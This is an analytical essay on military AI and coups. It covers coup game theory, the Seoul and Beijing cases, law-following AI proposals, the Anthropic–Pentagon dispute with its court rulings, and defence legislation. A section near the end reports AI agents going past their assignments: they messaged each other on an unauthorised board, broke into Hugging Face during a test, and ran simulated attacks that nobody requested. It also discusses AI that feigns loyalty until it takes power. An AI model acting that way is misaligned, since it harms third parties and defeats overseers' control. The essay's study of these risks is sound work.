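But each officer's decision during a coup depends on what he expects the others to do. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in Ghana's many coups and the efforts to stop them. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid a battle within their own army, so each tries to guess which side will win and joins it. This is why plotters hurry to the radio station to announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe them and join, the coup succeeds.

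If all ten commanders back the expected winner, and the president looks like the winner 80 per cent of the time, each still agrees 80 per cent of the time. But they agree or refuse together, so replacing eight of them changes nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the president looks like the winner half the time, and each commander has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing when he does and a 61 per cent chance when he doesn't. The average is still 80 per cent, but all ten would agree 46 per cent of the time, and two commanders would both agree 68 per cent of the time.

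| How the commanders decide | Chance of success with ten | Chance of success with two |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, and all must agree | 11% | 64% |
| Partly by guessing who will win, and all must agree | 46% | 68% |
| Entirely by guessing who will win, and all must agree | 80% | 80% |
| Separately, but half of them are enough | 99% | 96% |

Singh's account therefore suggests that having many officers was never as strong a safeguard as the first row implies, and that replacing them with machines would remove less protection. But it also suggests that automating a few units could lead the rest to obey. For example, an army might have ten units whose commanders will each back the president only once three other units have visibly done so. Nobody wants to be among the first three, so nobody moves. If three of the units are automated and obey at once, the other seven commanders follow, and the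 president has the whole army.

Plotters could also use AI, rather than a radio station, to announce that a coup has succeeded. Davidson and colleagues describe a military in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked it could have it tell them all at once that the coup was already over and won. That message might be harder to doubt than a radio broadcast, which an officer in Ghana could at least suspect was a bluff.

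The arithmetic depends on how many people must agree rather than how many soldiers there are, so one remedy is to keep the officers even if machines replace the soldiers. Davidson and colleagues suggest putting junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use the weapons only through them. Alternatively, several officials might have to approve an order to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto it. They also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The first two proposals are command limits and resemble coup-proofing, so they could slow an army down in the same ways. The third is a use limit and would hinder an army little in a foreign war.

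### Seoul and Beijing

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so he needed to stop its members from meeting. Special forces set out by helicopter, but a colonel in the Capital Defense Command held them outside Seoul's restricted airspace for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Another colonel later testified that he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not done so. Yoon disputes this.

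Shortly after 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave part of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties passively.

Several things went right besides the stalling. Parliamentary staff barricaded the corridors with furniture, crowds blocked vehicles outside, and members climbed over fences to get in. The operation was also badly planned, and many soldiers learned what their mission was only on the way. But the helicopters landed a little over an hour before the vote, and if they had arrived forty minutes earlier, the soldiers would probably have found far fewer members inside.

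The troops did go to the parliament, and none of these officers openly refused at the start. Instead, they asked questions and moved slowly. Engineers could build some of this into a machine, for example with software that denies airspace to any flight without a stated purpose. But no army would buy a system built to fake slowness when an order looks doubtful, because it could do the same in a real war.

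In Beijing in 1989, open refusal achieved much less. In May, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his 38th Group Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. The 38th went in under other officers, and on the night of 3 June its men fired into crowds on the main road from the west. Troops killed at least several hundred people in the city, and possibly many more. Commanders of another army, the 28th, made little effort to advance, but this did not save the protest either, and they later lost their posts.

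China's leaders had brought in units from many different armies, so they could do without any one of them. The last row of the table shows this situation. If a ruler has ten commanders but needs only five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, then more than 99 per cent of the time at least five will agree. In Seoul, by contrast, a few units had about two hours to reach one building, so a few slow officers made a difference.

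Civilians can also talk soldiers into turning back, which they could not do with an autonomous vehicle. When the first convoys tried to enter Beijing in May 1989, residents surrounded the trucks and talked to the men inside, and the troops withdrew. The government needed two more weeks to try again.

### When soldiers change sides

Two cases are too few to show how often soldiers refuse. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan say this is partly because soldiers are more likely to change sides when large, peaceful crowds include their friends and relatives. Campaigns that won over members of the security forces were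 much more likely to succeed.

Researchers have also studied why some armies defect and others don't. In 2011 Tunisia's army would not save the president, while most Syrian units kept fighting for Bashar al-Assad, although many individual soldiers deserted. The political scientist Eva Bellin attributes much of this difference to how officers got their jobs. Tunisian officers' careers could outlast the president, but many Syrian officers belonged to Assad's religious minority and expected to fall with him.

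It is hard to tell how much defections cause a government to fall. If soldiers back the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, they will desert a government that is already collapsing, and some defections will result from its collapse rather than cause it. The safeguard may also have been weakening before AI played any part. By Chenoweth's later count, only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s.

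So human refusal protects people best when soldiers resemble the crowd and the ruler's prospects look poor. Rulers have long known this and chosen their units accordingly. AI would give the same advantage to a ruler with no loyal minority to recruit from, including an elected one, and the machines would keep obeying orders when he began to lose.

### Machines that refuse

A strong objection to this argument is that human soldiers have a terrible record. In July 1942 the German officer Wilhelm Trapp told his battalion of about 500 reserve policemen that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that about a dozen stepped forward at once. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500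 people that day. Most of these men were middle-aged, and few were committed Nazis. If about one man in forty refuses at the outset when refusal is safe, we shouldn't overestimate the restraint that would be lost by replacing soldiers with machines.

Machines also have some advantages as subordinates, such as not taking revenge for dead friends. An inspector can give a copy of the same model the same unlawful order a thousand times and count how often it complies, which nobody can do with a battalion. A system can also keep a record of every order and response. But records restrain a ruler only if people outside his control can read them, and military records are usually secret. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to share logs of the most powerful systems with several independent parties when they cannot share the systems themselves.

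The most ambitious version of this reply is law-following AI, a design in which an AI agent refuses orders that break the law, whoever gives them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for high-stakes work such as government. The paper argues that agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, and calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". In one of its scenarios, a hacking team called Cyber SEAL Team Six takes control of a political candidate's self-driving bus and steers it off a bridge.

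The case for the design starts with the fact that an AI agent that breaks the law faces neither prison nor a lawsuit, while a human official may face either. An agent loyal only to its boss would obey the law only to keep the boss out of trouble, so it would have no reason to obey when nobody could find out. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine out of spite. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but he might have nobody to sue if an AI system running the prison did the same.

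O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this their central innovation. A court can't deter a machine with prison, so the people who build and test it would have to do most of the work of making it obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that someone verify that an agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before it gets any government power.

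The proposal is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a three-day meeting of more than forty scholars and warns that participants may disagree with many of the ideas in it.

Keeping AI agents out of government altogether would be simpler. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt it would last. Citizens would miss out on better services, regulators may need AI to check on private AI, and rivals abroad might not hold back. They see law-following AI agents as a way to get the benefits of AI in the places where abuse would be worst, including armies and intelligence agencies.

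### Who decides what the law is?

The order to drag South Korea's legislators out of their chamber would have been easy for an AI system to judge. The constitution gives the National Assembly the power to end martial law and gives the president no power to stop it from meeting. It would have been harder to judge whether President Yoon could declare martial law at all that night, since presidents may do so in some emergencies. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had acted illegally, while an AI system ordered to fly the helicopters would have had only minutes to decide.

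An agent that relies on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion that no court would accept, and thousands of copies would act on it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, but they admit that many rules binding the executive never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. The agent would also have to ignore the chance that its boss could bribe the judge or obtain a pardon.

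In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents that sometimes reject those interpretations. If it can't, the safeguard fails to restrain the president, its main target. If agents follow judges instead, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random.

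Davidson and colleagues have the same worry about any committee with final authority. Nobody would obey a supreme court that declared itself the government, but machines trained to defer to it completely might. The researchers consider training AI to predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but concede that this is not well defined. They most firmly advise testing systems on a very large number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

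A more ordinary problem is that AI systems would refuse some legal orders by mistake. Suppose an army gives its systems 100,000 orders a year, of which ten are illegal, and the systems judge 99 per cent of orders correctly. They would refuse about ten illegal orders and about 1,000 legal ones. Commanders would understandably demand a way to override refusals, which is also what someone planning a coup needs. Limiting refusals to a few clearly prohibited acts, such as firing on civilians at home or detaining legislators, would produce fewer mistakes but miss subtler abuses.

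Law-following AI also would not refuse to commit an injustice that the law permits. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the policy that had forced Japanese Americans from their homes. An agent that predicted court rulings perfectly would have helped enforce it. A human soldier might have refused on moral grounds, although very few did. Davidson and colleagues note that some steps towards a coup may be legal too, so they want separate rules against those steps.

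A force that can refuse clearly unlawful orders can still be under civilian control. Feaver says that civilians have the right to be wrong, but he doesn't mean that soldiers must commit crimes for them. American soldiers already have a duty to disobey such orders, and a machine that did the same would leave civilians with all the authority they legally have. That would no longer be true if the machine refused orders that were lawful but unwise, because it would then be acting like the kind of officer Huntington warned against. Nor would it be true if a supplier chose the grounds for refusal without a legislature's approval, which is the issue at the centre of the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

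A machine that refuses illegal orders is also safer than one that enforces the law on its own initiative. If an AI system concluded that the president had broken the constitution and sent drones to arrest him, that would be a coup, whatever its legal reasoning. But refusal alone may not stop a coup by others. Small coups succeed when the rest of the army stays out, so an AI army that only refused illegal orders might do nothing while sixty human soldiers took the palace, unless someone gave it a lawful order to stop them.

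### Agents that obey nobody

Law-following AI works only if developers can make a system do what they intend. Davidson and colleagues think a coup plotter might not need that control, and could succeed for a while with AI that only pretended to be loyal, until it seized power for itself. Tests in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that developers have this much control. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

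The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether agents would attack targets outside their assignment in a simulation. The Next Web reported the findings in September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In about 29 per cent of runs, a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for, compared with about 6 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so these are not the rates to expect from the public product. Neither test involved weapons.

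In these failures, the agents went beyond what people had asked of them, apparently because doing so helped with the task, whereas a soldier who refuses an order objects to it. This offers some protection against a coup, since a plotter can't fully trust such agents either, but it would be strange to rely on it. For an army at war, it is dangerous. Orders tell soldiers which targets they may attack as well as which they must, and an agent that broke into a neutral country's network to finish its assignment could widen a war before any officer knew.

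The Hugging Face incident also bears on two earlier arguments. The first is that machines are easier to audit than people. METR could study more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, a record few human conspirators would leave behind, but the record did not prevent the break-in. The second argument assumes that commanders decide separately. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so the copies didn't all behave alike, but an army still shouldn't treat ten copies of the same model that can talk to each other as ten independent votes.

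For military use, the obvious precaution is to add barriers that don't depend on the agent's own restraint. A system meant to work on one network can have credentials for that network alone. Davidson and colleagues propose a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that runs on fixed code and doesn't need the model's cooperation. It resembles the coded locks that keep nuclear weapons inert until someone authorises their use, but the off-switch has to reach a weapon that is already in use, possibly while an enemy is jamming the signal.

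Such barriers can keep an agent within its orders, but they can't distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. A general who wants reliable AI will test whether it stays within its assignment, but a system could always pass that test and still carry out an order to arrest the opposition.

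## Who may set the limits on military AI?

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a large contract and accepted two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Eight months later, after Anthropic refused to remove the limits, the department banned the company. People disagreed about whether the limits were wise and whether a company should set any. Some would leave such decisions to the executive, some to suppliers and some to Congress. Others would have the state own the technology, or at least be able to replace it, so that no supplier could obstruct the military.

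### From contract to ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a usage policy (a list of things the customer agrees not to do). The policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

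These terms did not worry the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI site. The department now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Between December and March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, argued about this by email and exchanged draft clauses.

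Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He also thought surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

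In January 2026 Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum made "any lawful use" compulsory in his department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had ever raised such concerns.

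Hegseth then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory. Using the Act would have kept Claude in the systems that the designation was supposed to protect from it, though the threats were not quite contradictory, since an army can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts.

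Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

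Anthropic received the formal notices on 4 March. That morning Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, with the comment "I think we are very close here". In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

### Two laws, two rulings

The department had issued its designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won an early round in California on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to pause the other designation, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. The final rulings, in August and September, also went in opposite directions.

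In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

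The government gave all its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, and the government offered no evidence in reply. Once a copy of Claude is on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first.

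The government then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's growing hostility in the press. Lin held that this was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban. She agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers, but she struck down the wider punishment. Her permanent injunction still stands, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

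The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713), which doesn't require an adversary. As The National Law Review explains, the Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" neutrally, so training Claude to decline certain tasks was enough, whatever the supplier's motives.

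MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from government users and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Mondaq reports that the department also skipped the advance notice the Act requires, but that the majority called this a harmless error.

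Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the Act at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The majority has a fair point about the text, since Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. But its reading of "manipulate" could cover a great many suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

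The two episodes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in an operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

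The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. The California court called the military's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both descriptions may be partly right. Anthropic can't access a delivered copy of Claude to stop a forbidden use, but its training has already affected which requests that copy will refuse. An officer can test for these refusals before relying on the model. The worry about refusals applies to every supplier's model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others.

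Another disagreement is over whether Anthropic wanted a role in operations. In his memorandum, Michael accused it of demanding one. He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, which it was, but Michael's complaint is also understandable, because an officer who had to call a company during a battle would be waiting for its consent.

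On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, with the petition still pending, the government urged the court to deny it (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

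Meanwhile, the Department of War may bar contractors from using Claude in work under its contracts, but they can generally use it in unrelated parts of their business. In October, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted that the department had still not posted the formal order it needs for a broad exclusion.

### How much the law already rules out

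A promise to use AI only lawfully protects people only as much as the law does. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict wiretaps and searches, but they put much weaker limits on buying data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone-location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that this ruling doesn't cover data anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that its staff had searched purchased location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years, without warrants. The House passed a bill to restrict such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

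Amodei was therefore right that the law leaves a large gap. Five searches are hardly mass surveillance, but the agency used people to do them, and AI could search far more often.

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. No US statute requires a person to approve each target. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

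The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Under a 2023 law, the secretary has to tell the defence committees about a change within 30 days of making it, so a new secretary could weaken the directive weeks before informing Congress.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's usage policy | The supplier, unless a contract fixes it | That supplier's products | The supplier, if it learns of a breach |
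| A contract | The supplier and the department together | Products sold under it | Either of them, in court |
| Directive 3000.09 | The department | All the department's autonomous weapons | The department |
| A statute | Congress, with the president or over a veto | Whatever Congress chooses | Courts, if someone is able to sue, and Congress through its control of money |

OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic, tried to combine several of these. It published a clause that bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the department relaxed its policy, the clause might prohibit less. OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

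OpenAI's interpretation may be correct, but the public can't enforce it. Anthropic's limits were also hard to enforce, because the company couldn't see how the department used Claude and would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or the press.

### Leave it to the elected commander

The department's best argument is accountability. Voters elect the president, who answers for the wars the country fights, but they didn't elect Amodei. The maker of a fighter jet doesn't choose its targets either. The argument is also practical, since an officer planning an operation may depend on dozens of companies' products and can't find out what each company thinks of the plan.

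The only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the argument that a supplier able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is true and gives the department a good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms it can't accept, but it doesn't explain why a boot manufacturer should have to stop using Claude.

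Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, extended the argument using Amodei's comparison between selling advanced chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argued, no government could let a private company decide how to use it, any more than it would let a company control its own atomic bombs. In his view, people who warn that AI could overturn the balance of power should expect the state to insist on controlling it.

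Thompson's comparison explains why governments won't leave frontier AI alone, but the history of nuclear weapons doesn't support giving the Pentagon whatever terms it wants. In 1946 Congress gave control of the atomic bomb to a civilian commission rather than the armed forces. Companies could also decline to take part. DuPont, which had built and run the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, during the war, left in 1946. General Electric took over, and nobody declared DuPont a threat to national security.

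A bomb has very few uses, whereas a model that helps plan an air strike can also correct a student's essay. In his March essay on the dispute, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed war without giving the US government control of every factory. The comparison with bombs may become more accurate as models grow more dangerous, especially if they get better at hacking or designing pathogens. Even then, it would best support control over those abilities, and neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned them.

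The main objection to letting the executive set the limits is that some of them exist to restrain the executive. Voters can't punish surveillance they don't know about. George W. Bush won re-election in November 2004, thirteen months before the public learned that the National Security Agency had been bypassing the surveillance court. By then, he could not run again.

### A company's right to refuse

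Amodei claimed only that a company may decide what it will sell. In his statement of 26 February he accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The blogger Scott Alexander defended Anthropic largely on this ground. The department had signed a contract containing the limits, and if it no longer liked them, it could end the contract and buy from someone else.

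This argument holds even if Anthropic is wrong about surveillance or weapons. People in a free country can turn down work for reasons that others find foolish, and they can usually refuse the government as they would any other customer.

Amodei's case is most persuasive on autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer may know about faults that the buyer doesn't. If an engineer thinks a bridge can hold only ten tons, she should say so even when the army wants to drive a tank across it. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his larger complaint about surveillance was that the government shouldn't be doing it at all, even where the law allows it. A company can decline to help, but whether the practice should be legal is a question for legislators.

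A right to refuse also protects refusals that Anthropic's supporters would oppose. A company with large sales in China could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan. Companies can also drop good limits. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the programme that grew into the Maven system. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. Maven continued with other suppliers, and Google abandoned the promise in February 2025.

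Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. But three days earlier he had told the company that he had many other suppliers. If so, Anthropic could withhold Claude but couldn't stop an operation. Its refusal would also give Americans little protection from surveillance, because the department could use a competitor's model. A limit set by suppliers would protect the public reliably only if every capable supplier adopted it, and then a few companies would be making national policy.

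Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, criticised both sides. He thought limits like Anthropic's looked more like public policy than ordinary contract terms, and that the department had reason to object to a private company setting them. But a government can cancel a contract it dislikes, and Ball thought it was far worse to try to cut a company off from its other customers for refusing new terms. He and Patel joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

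Lin's ruling is close to Ball's position, because it lets the department stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic further. That position is sensible, but it settles only how the government should treat a supplier that refuses, not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance when another supplier agrees.

### Congress and the defence bill

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also filed a brief for Anthropic, but he thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI. In his view, neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive should decide alone how far the military may go with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, argues that contracts are a poor way to make such policy. Two parties negotiate them, often in private, and can change them the same way. The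 public has no chance to comment, and the next supplier may agree to something different. A statute could cover every model the department uses, and a new secretary couldn't cancel it.

Even a president fighting a war may need authority from Congress to act against private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because no law had authorised the seizure.

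The usual objection to letting Congress set the limits is that it is slow. By the time it agrees on a definition of an autonomous weapon, engineers may have built something the definition doesn't cover. Congress can also pass a vague compromise, or nothing. The defence bill for fiscal 2027 shows both the promise and the difficulty of this approach.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law, so that a secretary alone could no longer remove them. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear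 weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also assign the task of checking that they work in realistic conditions to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The committee did least on domestic surveillance, where existing law leaves the biggest gap, and its text there is less specific than several bills by individual Democrats.

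The House version of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) seems to restrain military AI less than the Senate version does. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, counts more than a dozen AI provisions in the Senate bill. Field also describes a House provision that would speed up the purchase of autonomous systems. The Senate bill would stop suppliers from training commercial models on government data. It would also allow the Pentagon to create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, a difference between the bills that negotiators have not settled.

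The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not debated its own because a vote to take it up failed on 14 July. Democrats objected to the level of spending and the war with Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). It did not expect either chamber to vote on a compromise before December. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, when Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal* (2026) urged members to examine it more closely.

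Democrats won both chambers on 3 November but don't take control until 3 January 2027. If the old Congress hasn't passed a compromise by then, both bills expire and the new Congress must start again, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. The AI rules might then return in a stronger form. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate committee largely followed, is in line to chair that committee. But Trump could veto a bill he disliked, and Democrats and their allies will hold only about 55 Senate seats, well short of the 67 votes needed to override him if all senators vote.

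Even a strict law might not settle what the department may do when a supplier's contract forbids a use the law permits. Congress would have to say specifically whether the department may do more than buy from another supplier.

### A model no supplier can withhold

A government that owned its AI model wouldn't have to negotiate over a supplier's terms. It could train the model to its own standards and let inspectors examine it without exposing a company's trade secrets. A civilian agency outside the Pentagon could hold the model, as the Atomic Energy Commission once held US nuclear weapons.

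The Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. But a government that owns the computers can still depend on companies for the models that run on them. To build a frontier model itself, it would have to compete with those companies for engineers and keep improving the model every few months. Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts that the state would lose some of the private experts' competence if it tightened control. Officers would soon ask for the commercial models back if the government's model fell a year behind.

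Being able to replace a model is cheaper than owning one, and the department already has some of that ability. Anthropic can't switch off a copy of Claude that it has delivered, so it can't abandon the troops in the middle of a battle. It can refuse to supply the next version or to renew the contract. Such a refusal matters a great deal when models improve quickly, but it leaves the department some time to find a substitute. The department took about eight months to stop using Claude, and it could shorten the next switch by testing several models on the same work and keeping a replacement ready.

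With several suppliers, a veto becomes unlikely. Suppose the department has four, and each has a one in four chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, all four will refuse in only one case in 256. But their decisions may not be independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, and a use that horrifies engineers at one company may well horrify engineers at the others. Someone worried about surveillance might welcome the greater chance of a joint refusal, while the department might see it as a reason to own a model.

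The biggest objection to state ownership is that it removes an obstacle to abuse as well as to legitimate operations. Davidson and colleagues worry about military AI that puts loyalty to a head of state above the law. Engineers at a private company might refuse to build such a system, or tell a newspaper about it. A government training its own model in secret could choose engineers who would do neither. If the state is to own its model, Congress would need to decide beforehand what the model must refuse to do, and give inspectors who don't answer to the president the right to test it.
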